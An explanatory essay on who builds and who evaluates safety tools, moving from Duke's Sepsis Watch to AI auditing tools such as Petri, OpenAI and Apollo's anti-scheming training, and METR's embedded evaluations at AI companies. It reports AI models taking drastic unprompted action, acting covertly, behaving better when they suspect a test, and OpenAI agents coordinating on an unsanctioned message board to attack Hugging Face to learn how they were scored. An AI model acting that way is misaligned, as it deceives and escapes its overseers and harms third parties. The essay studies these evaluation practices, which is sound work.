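Duke's clinicians shaped Sepsis Watch in ways that had little to do with its algorithm. An earlier warning system at Duke had worn staff out with alarms without improving patients' outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how the clinicians decided to send the new alerts to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, rather than to the emergency department's own staff. A nurse reviews the list of patients and phones the emergency doctor about anyone at high risk. The doctor has to confirm the diagnosis before the program lists the patient for treatment.

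The nurses met repeatedly with the interface designers. The first version let users "snooze" a patient, who then disappeared from the screen for 12 hours. The second version removed that option and kept every patient visible. Sepsis Watch began as a display of risk scores and became a program for managing the whole course of treatment. The team also worked with regulatory officials to make sure that it counted as decision support rather than as a diagnostic device, for which regulators may require evidence such as usability tests.

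*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that Sepsis Watch was also accurate at Summa Health, with AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Many of the testers had worked on the original project. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, lists authors from Duke, Summa Health and a company called Cohere Med, including the original project's leaders. The result is good evidence that the model works outside Duke, but an independent team has yet to confirm it.

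Suchi Saria's research group at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Saria also founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells it, so the group had a financial interest in its own studies. Unlike the tests of Epic's model, these studies, published in 2022, examined how clinicians responded to alerts and what happened to patients. Clinicians reviewed most of the alerts. Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged, those whose alert a clinician quickly confirmed were less likely to die than the others.

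That comparison can mislead even if nobody involved is biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm has no effect on anyone's survival. It flags 100 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 5% die, and 100 with confusing symptoms, of whom 15% die. Doctors quickly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 20 of the confusing ones. Then

deaths among confirmed patients = (80 × 5% + 20 × 15%) / 100 = 7%,

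and the figure for the other patients is 13%. The useless alarm seems to prevent almost half of deaths. The Hopkins researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, which should remove some of this problem, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

Another way to look for an effect on deaths is to compare the same hospital before and after it installs an alarm. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* did this for an alarm called COMPOSER in two emergency departments. The death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received all the recommended treatment rose by 5 points. This method avoids comparing patients whom doctors found easy to diagnose with those they found hard, but other changes in the departments at the same time could have contributed to these improvements.

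| Alarm | Who built it | Who tested it | Accuracy (AUROC) | Use by staff | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | Epic | Epic and outside researchers | 0.76–0.83 (Epic); 0.65 on average (outsiders) | Not measured in these tests | Not measured in these tests |
| Epic, version 2 | Epic, with training on each hospital's records | Epic and researchers at hospitals that use it | 0.83–0.86 (Epic); 0.82–0.92 (Wong and colleagues) | Not measured in these tests | Not measured in these tests |
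| Sepsis Watch | Duke's clinicians and data scientists | Duke, with Summa Health and a company | 0.91–0.96 (Valan and colleagues) | Nurses review patients and phone doctors; no comparison with other alarms | Not established |
| TREWS | A Johns Hopkins group | The same group | Higher than Epic's version 2, but never tested side by side | Clinicians reviewed most alerts | Fewer deaths when clinicians confirmed alerts quickly; not randomised |

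### Did co-design make the difference?

The tests in the first and third rows of the table used different definitions of sepsis, so comparing them doesn't show that an alarm works better when clinicians help to build it. The definition alone can change the result considerably. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on one set of patients under three standard definitions, and its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

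The choice of patients can matter even more. In the same study, the model had an AUROC of 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department to hospital. The full group included many people who went home the same day, and they are easy to score lower than patients with sepsis. The Summa Health test of Sepsis Watch took place in emergency departments, whereas the outside studies of Epic's first version looked at patients admitted to hospital. When Wong and colleagues ran that first version on emergency and hospital patients together, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Much of the apparent advantage of Sepsis Watch could therefore come from testing it on patients who are easier to classify.

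Wong and colleagues ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients, which makes this the fairest comparison in this evidence. The second version was more accurate at all four health systems. Epic had changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis, and each hospital had trained the model on its own records. None of these changes requires nurses to join a design team, so co-design may not be necessary for accuracy, at least when hospitals can supply good data.

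Duke's nurses and doctors contributed most to the tool's fit with hospital work, by deciding who should get an alert and what that person should do next. AUROC doesn't measure this. To find out whether having staff design the response to alerts helps patients, researchers could keep the model the same and change only that response. Hundreds of hospitals already run the second version of Epic's model. Researchers could randomly choose some of them to let their staff redesign the response while the others keep their present one, then compare how soon patients get antibiotics and how many die.

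Epic's alarm also shows that users can be good evaluators of a tool they did not build. Michigan's hospital used the first version, so its researchers had the patient records and knew when doctors usually start to suspect sepsis. They had no design of their own to defend, and the hospital stood to gain from learning that its alarm was poor. A hospital that trains the second version on its own records will find it harder to evaluate the alarm independently, because it has helped build it.

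## AI safety tools built by or with the companies that use them

The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis alarm had no part in making it. In frontier AI, by contrast, a company often builds the tool for testing its own models, and outsiders then use it. Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, began this way.

### How Petri works

Researchers who test by hand whether a model deceives people have to invent a situation, build the fake emails and software for it, run the model and read everything it writes. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses other AI models to do most of this work.

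The researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short plain-English description of what to test. An *auditor* model turns it into a scenario and plays every part except that of the model under test (the *target*). It writes the background instructions, speaks as the user, and makes up the results when the target tries to use a tool. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Afterwards a *judge* model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on scales such as deception and flattery. The tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 of these scales and over 170 ready-made seeds. Users can also write their own.

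In one of Anthropic's examples, the model being tested had a routine job at a fictional company, such as summarising documents, and some of the documents contained evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to expose the company on their own initiative. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The researchers varied the scenario and found that models were more likely to try to expose the company when their instructions gave them wide freedom to act and when the company's leaders were complicit.

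### Choices that move the score

The builder chooses the default scenarios, and scores depend heavily on them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, and that this number is "largely arbitrary". The choice of scenarios can also reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, model X misbehaves in 10% of scenarios that invite flattery and 40% of those that invite sabotage, while model Y misbehaves in 30% and 20%. On a test with 70 flattery scenarios and 30 sabotage scenarios, X fails 19 times and Y 27 times. With 30 flattery scenarios and 70 sabotage scenarios, X fails 31 times and Y 23 times.

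At launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic could have got this result without favouring itself, because a company that worries about certain behaviours will both train its models to avoid them and write tests for them. Its models should therefore do well on its own tests, much as pupils do well on tests written by the developers of their reading programme.

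The choice of judge can also affect the results, because judges often come from the same underlying models as the targets and may share their biases (SiliconANGLE, 2025). For version 2, Anthropic used auditors from two companies and had models from three companies score every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results and were about equal, so Claude's good result does not seem to depend on Claude being the judge.

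A harder problem is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic said at launch that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated comparisons with other models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem by showing target models a Petri transcript beside a real one and asking which was more realistic. If the two kinds were indistinguishable, the targets would choose Petri's half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time.

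The researchers then had the auditor draft several versions of each action and revise them in response to the target's own criticism. This raised the two figures to 26% and 6%. It also raised scores for concerning behaviour for three of the four targets but lowered them for GPT-5.5, partly because the realistic scenarios no longer provoked the drastic steps that model used to take, such as emailing a regulator. A builder who decides how much computing power to spend on realism may therefore affect which company's model looks safer.

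Builders can also make a tool too alarming. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor when its targets' behaviour scored as highly concerning, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and kept false alarms low by including harmless targets in training.

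### What Petri's transfer changed

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a version before its public release and used it to build tests for Sonnet 4.5. The institute later extended the tool to look for sabotage by a model working as a research assistant in an AI company. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 rated the extended version's transcripts as less test-like than the original's in 74% of comparisons. The institute found initial evidence that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 does not tend towards sabotage, but it tried only a limited set of scenarios. It tested Anthropic's model with a tool that Anthropic had started and the institute had partly rebuilt.

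In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes tools for evaluating AI. Anthropic said this would help keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral and credible.

The transfer mainly changed one of the four parts of independence, organisation. Meridian and the British institute's Red Team now run the project, so Anthropic no longer decides which scenarios and scales come with it. The people working on it changed less. PyPI (2026), a public software library, lists Kai Fronsdal, Petri's original lead author, as author of the version released a month before the announcement. Ahlqvist and colleagues' paper, which Fronsdal co-wrote, gives his affiliations as the institute and Meridian, and one of its senior authors works at Anthropic. This continuity keeps people who know the tool on the project, but it also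 keeps the social ties that Kwak expects to influence judgment, whoever owns the code.

Anthropic did not say in its announcement who would pay for Meridian's work. After the transfer, Anthropic still decides who may test an unreleased Claude model and which of its own Petri results it publishes. The models used as auditors and judges also still mostly come from the companies whose models are being tested. The sample commands in Meridian's documentation use two Claude models to audit and judge an OpenAI model, although a user can easily substitute others.

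Petri's code had been public since October 2025, so outsiders could already inspect and change it. The transfer is therefore most useful to a regulator or rival company that wants a standard test set by someone other than Anthropic. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know how thoroughly Anthropic has tested its next model.

### A classifier that needed government knowledge

Unlike Petri, a tool for detecting attempts to build nuclear weapons requires secret information. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that private firms struggle to develop tests from classified material at scale, and cannot develop any from the most sensitive material. They suggest that governments and outside specialists build such tests together.

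Anthropic did something similar with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as those about nuclear medicine, in a form it could share with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into the two kinds. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier sorted about 96% of invented prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagging none of the harmless ones.

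The builders produced these figures themselves, in a test with a few hundred prompts. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts on average would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of them. When Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, it raised false alarms, for example about people discussing news from the Middle East. The company reduced these by having a model look at groups of flagged conversations together.

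The NNSA is an unusually good partner for co-design because it has knowledge that Anthropic lacks and gains nothing if Claude sells well. Like the doctors who helped build Duke's sepsis alarm, it wants the tool to flag real danger. That lowers the risk of a lenient design but doesn't replace independent testing. The public evidence shows that the classifier worked on invented prompts and went into use, but not whether it has stopped anyone from getting dangerous help.

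### Training a model not to scheme

OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on a way to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. As a proxy for scheming, they measured how often models took covert actions, which are deliberate attempts to withhold or distort information that matters to the task. They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

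OpenAI did most of the training and Apollo led the evaluation, which is close to the arrangement where insiders do the work and outsiders measure the results. But Apollo also built some of the training environments, so it was partly judging its own work. The researchers reduced this problem by having different people build the test environments, using different methods. Apollo also needed OpenAI's help to read the models' hidden written reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. Its access was limited and lasted for the length of the project.

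OpenAI then ran an internal test based on conversations like those people have with ChatGPT. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of about two, compared with about 30 in the joint tests. The company's own test showed the smaller improvement, the reverse of the usual developer effect, and OpenAI published it. The tests measured different things, so the factors are not directly comparable.

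The models' awareness of being tested may account for part of the gap. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about evaluation from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. Training had also made the models more likely to notice a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a later study by one researcher from OpenAI and one from Apollo, found that models' reasoning about how they might be graded or monitored often survived alignment training. The two organisations showed a large improvement in their tests and a smaller one in conditions closer to ordinary use, but it is uncertain how much of either would remain if the models never suspected a test.

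### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The safer approach depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, and each company had trained its models according to its own view of this.

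Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is more convincing because a rival has no reason to hide the other company's faults and some reason to exaggerate them. But each company knew that the other was about to publish too, so both had a reason to be polite, as does an evaluator who hopes for repeat business.

The exercise also removed only some of a builder's advantages. Anthropic's auditor ran 50 investigations of each model, and Claude models did much of the summarising and scoring. Anthropic warned that its software did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice and may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models. A cross-company test therefore works best if the company being tested can check the set-up but cannot change the findings.

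### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

A company can also influence a test by paying for it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper the same day to say that OpenAI had supported the work. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support. FrontierMath measures ability, not danger, but the same conflict of interest could arise with any test.

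Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement before o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

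Holding back solutions is a better safeguard than a promise because it allows a check. If a model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen with solutions, but only 10% of 50 equally hard problems whose solutions were held back, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. But 50 problems are too few to distinguish a real gap of five percentage points from chance.

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's higher December figure came from a different version of the model, run with more computing power on a different subset of the problems, so the gap is not clear evidence of a large developer effect. These differences could explain the gap even if OpenAI did not train on the answers, and there is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark still damaged trust, because it gave readers who would otherwise have accepted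 the December figure a reason to doubt it.

### Customers as a source of feedback

Some researchers see commercial payment as a strength. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay from inside Apollo Research, argues that some tools can both earn money and reduce the risks from future AI systems capable of automating AI research. The essay accompanied the announcement that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

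Paying customers run a tool on far more cases than a research group can, and they complain when it fails. The essay argues that researchers would struggle to get as much data on real failures any other way. Its author expects the lessons to carry over to more dangerous systems, because those systems will probably resemble today's and because some problems overlap. Better control over what an AI agent may access, for example, protects a business against both a careless employee and a misaligned model. Investors may also fund large-scale work sooner than charities would. The author thought it would be possible to spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027.

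This is von Hippel's case for learning from users, and it works best for common failures. Suppose a customer runs an AI agent 10,000 times a month. If the agent accidentally deletes something important once in 1,000 runs, the customer will see ten examples a month, and the monitor's builders will soon learn to catch them. If it deliberately sabotages its work once in a million runs, the customer will see one example in about eight years and may not recognise it. A builder with hundreds of customers would collect more examples, but would still need researchers to work out what sabotage looks like.

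The essay warns that a company may get "pulled sideways". It might start by selling safety evaluations to AI companies, find that the same customers will pay more for tests of ability or for training environments, and gradually switch to supplying those. The author is also personally worried about motivated reasoning, because nearly every choice of profit over safety can be defended as helping safety in the long run. One reader's reply may be good business advice, but it is also a fair example of this reasoning. The reader argued that successful start-ups usually change direction, and that a company can build the safer product later, when it has more money.

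Apollo now builds software to monitor AI coding agents and also assesses the companies that make the underlying models. Businesses that buy a monitor want it to catch bad behaviour, so Apollo has a commercial reason to make it accurate. But if an AI company buys the monitor, Apollo has more to lose from giving that company a bad assessment. In the model of repeated contracts, this makes softening a finding more attractive. Apollo might also be tempted to exaggerate findings, since evidence that models scheme helps sell software that monitors them.

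Judging by its published record, Apollo Research doesn't appear to be a captured evaluator. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of companies' models since August 2024. Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and in 2026 it declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. Twelve of the 16 assessments were of OpenAI's models. Several recent ones found no great increase in risk, though Apollo also reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. The list doesn't show whether Apollo has softened any findings for OpenAI, its most frequent client, and most of the assessments predate any income from monitoring.

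Goodfire, which sells tools for studying what happens inside AI models, has a clearer role as one of the four groups in OpenAI's embedded assessments. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work but welcomes the extra help. Goodfire's work is formative evaluation, so the public should not count it as an independent judgment that OpenAI's models are safe, even though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

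Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that its founders value their independence. But a sale at that price would be worth far more than any assessment fee, so a rule that covered only fees would leave out most of the conflict of interest.

### Fewer bad scores and fewer bad outcomes

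Most of the public evidence about Petri concerns its adoption. A government institute with its own experts uses Petri, which suggests that it is helpful, but people also adopt tools because they are free and already available. According to the essay on safety products, even its most promising example, monitoring, is still unproven in practice.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Anthropic researchers Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. This is direct evidence that the method can detect harm, but the test included only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

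In the other study, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, using public tests to measure progress. The best methods also improved the models' scores on Petri, which suggests the models had learned more than the answers to particular tests. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper, shows that a single Claude model served as both auditor and judge, and Anthropic calls Petri only a proxy for real-world misbehaviour.

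Duke's team could at least measure how soon its patients got antibiotics. For comparable evidence, an AI company could record which problems a tool found before a model's release and what the company changed in response, but someone outside the company would have to count how often users then ran into the same problems.

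## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A company can train a model until it passes every safety test without making it safer. Suppose a model deceives people in 20% of test conversations halfway through training and in none at the end. Training may have removed the deception, or it may have taught the model to recognise tests and behave well in them. An outsider who receives only the finished model sees no deception in the tests in either case. Someone inside the company could find out what the training rewarded, test copies of the model saved at earlier stages (called *checkpoints*) and search the records of its real work for deception that the tests no longer catch.

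Testing just before release would also be too late for some dangers Apollo Research describes, such as a misaligned model that starts running without permission inside the company or corrupts the training of its successor.

These are good reasons to let outsiders in, but they don't show that the outsiders will stay candid once inside. There is little public evidence on that question, and much of it comes from METR, the nonprofit that now has staff working inside Anthropic.

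### Four companies and a silent exit

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public details. It then wrote one public report on all four.

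The main question was whether the agents could start a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some had been able to approve METR's earlier evaluations. But METR listed several other ways in which they could influence what readers saw:

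- A company could leave the project at any time before it had approved any of its non-public information for the report, and METR would not tell anyone.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.
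- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' safety or abilities.

The silent exit could have the largest effect. As an invented example, suppose five companies join, each independently has a 10% chance of a seriously embarrassing finding, and any company with such a finding leaves. The chance that at least one company leaves is then 41%, but the published report will contain no seriously embarrassing findings either way. METR named four participants, and readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

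The policy on unflattering claims has some justification, since an evaluator shouldn't publish weak and irrelevant criticism. But METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the project and smaller decisions along the way. It still stood by its conclusions. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so its account suggests that the wish for continued access can influence an evaluator even without payment.

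### A conclusion METR accepted on evidence it rejected

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and did not think it supported the conclusion.

Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the cited results showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, METR objected that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it, and that this could be dangerous too.

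METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of them.

METR published its original review together with an updated one that accounted for the changes Anthropic was expected to make, so readers can see what METR thought before the company responded. But Anthropic's case relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers did not consider whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

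This is good evidence that an evaluator can work closely with a company and still criticise it. METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports and had an interest in being invited to review more. In the model of repeated contracts, a purely self-interested evaluator is most likely to soften moderate findings, but METR published one in plain language. Its reputation or its sense of duty must have counted for more than it does in the model. But the criticism did Anthropic little harm, because METR agreed that the risk was very low. A finding that Anthropic should withdraw the model would have strained the relationship much more.

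### Testing monitors and investigating an attack

Evaluators have also gone into companies to test the systems that monitor AI agents for misbehaviour. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which METR announced in March 2026. In October, METR announced similar results from OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also spent three weeks.

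In this work the evaluator and the company mostly want the same thing. A member of Anthropic's staff proposed the first test, and a company that learns of a weakness can fix it. The tests are mainly formative, even though METR told the public about them, and doing them well gives the company a reason to invite the evaluator back. The results also show that a very small team can find serious problems, but not how many weaknesses it missed.

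METR had a harder task after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

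Nobody could have discovered this by testing one finished model from outside, because it happened when many agents worked together on the company's systems. But six days is a short time to judge the motives of hundreds of agents, and METR put the word "brief" in the title of its report. METR was also studying a known incident. An evaluator who comes in after an attack can't say much about misbehaviour that nobody has noticed, which would take more time and wider access to find.

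### The promises of September 2026

The incident increased public worry about AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators embedded in the company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan at once, without waiting for other companies.

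Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker, since a company could keep it without giving anyone an employee's access. OpenAI presented its November programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise, which the programme does not fulfil.

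Anthropic gave a team of six METR employees equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said they could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

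The main terms differ considerably between the two companies.

| Evaluator | Subject | What the evaluator can see | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools and systems, nearly as its own risk team sees them | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, related training data, test results and monitoring records | Four months |
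| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Two assessments planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December |

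OpenAI's fourth partner, Goodfire, works mainly for the company's own researchers, so it has a different role from the evaluators in the table.

METR can follow a problem from one part of Anthropic to another, while at OpenAI each group has its own subject, and the company and the evaluator agree on the material in advance. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results. The largest run is a sensible place to start, because a model that learns to cheat for rewards may well learn it there. But METR could not follow a suspicious pattern into a smaller run without a new agreement.

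Narrow access also has some advantages. It is easier to protect, and a team of six with four months may learn more from one well-defined question than from examining the whole company. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

### Payment and scale

METR and Transluce take no money from the companies they assess, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and workspace. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic does pay its other large evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. When it announced the funding, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

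According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, so Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. METR, a nonprofit, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's money alone could soon pay for more evaluation than all of METR's donors could.

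Accenture can supply far more people than METR and knows how businesses use AI. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to want them to trust the models, and Anthropic is also its client. Its assessments therefore deserve more caution than METR's, at least until its contract protects it from losing the work over an unwelcome finding. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

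It is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. Hugging Face would be an interesting choice because OpenAI's agents had attacked it and it has no obvious reason to be lenient with AI companies. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, in addition to access.

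### Conversations with staff

Employees often know about undocumented problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She criticised OpenAI's programme because only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

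Apollo may speak to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. MPR News also reports OpenAI's reply that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

That process affects what Apollo may publish. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Otherwise, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

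There is a good argument for requiring confirmation, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator should not publish office rumours as findings. But Apollo could check the claims itself if it had enough access to the records. The rule about unapproved staff is harder to defend. An engineer who is worried about a manager's decision may keep quiet if OpenAI will hear about any conversation with Apollo, and those with the most troubling information have the most reason to do so.

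Reading Slack would also help, because the evaluator would see what people wrote before they knew anyone would assess it. A company has legitimate reasons to restrict this access, since the messages also contain personal matters and trade secrets. But it could allow searches in channels about training and monitoring without opening every conversation.

OpenAI defended the programme. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and with credible partners, but he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce, which also says its access falls short of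 an employee's, supports the critics on the main point.

### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic therefore can't stop METR from telling the public that a risk is high, but it can have METR remove evidence that readers would need to judge whether METR is correct.

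The terms at OpenAI also treat conclusions and evidence differently. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the limits on Apollo's work, and calls this right an essential part of the agreement. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is stricter, because the public will not learn of its most worrying result if that result concerns such a model.

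Companies take a risk when they let outsiders see their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A group that holds secrets from several competing companies is an attractive target, which is a reason to keep sensitive records on the company's own equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with evaluators who work on site. The risk of theft doesn't determine what evaluators should be free to publish.

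### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR tested its terms with Anthropic on a question of great commercial and public importance: how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's own staff were the main users of the models, so an outsider could have learned very little about this from a finished product.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

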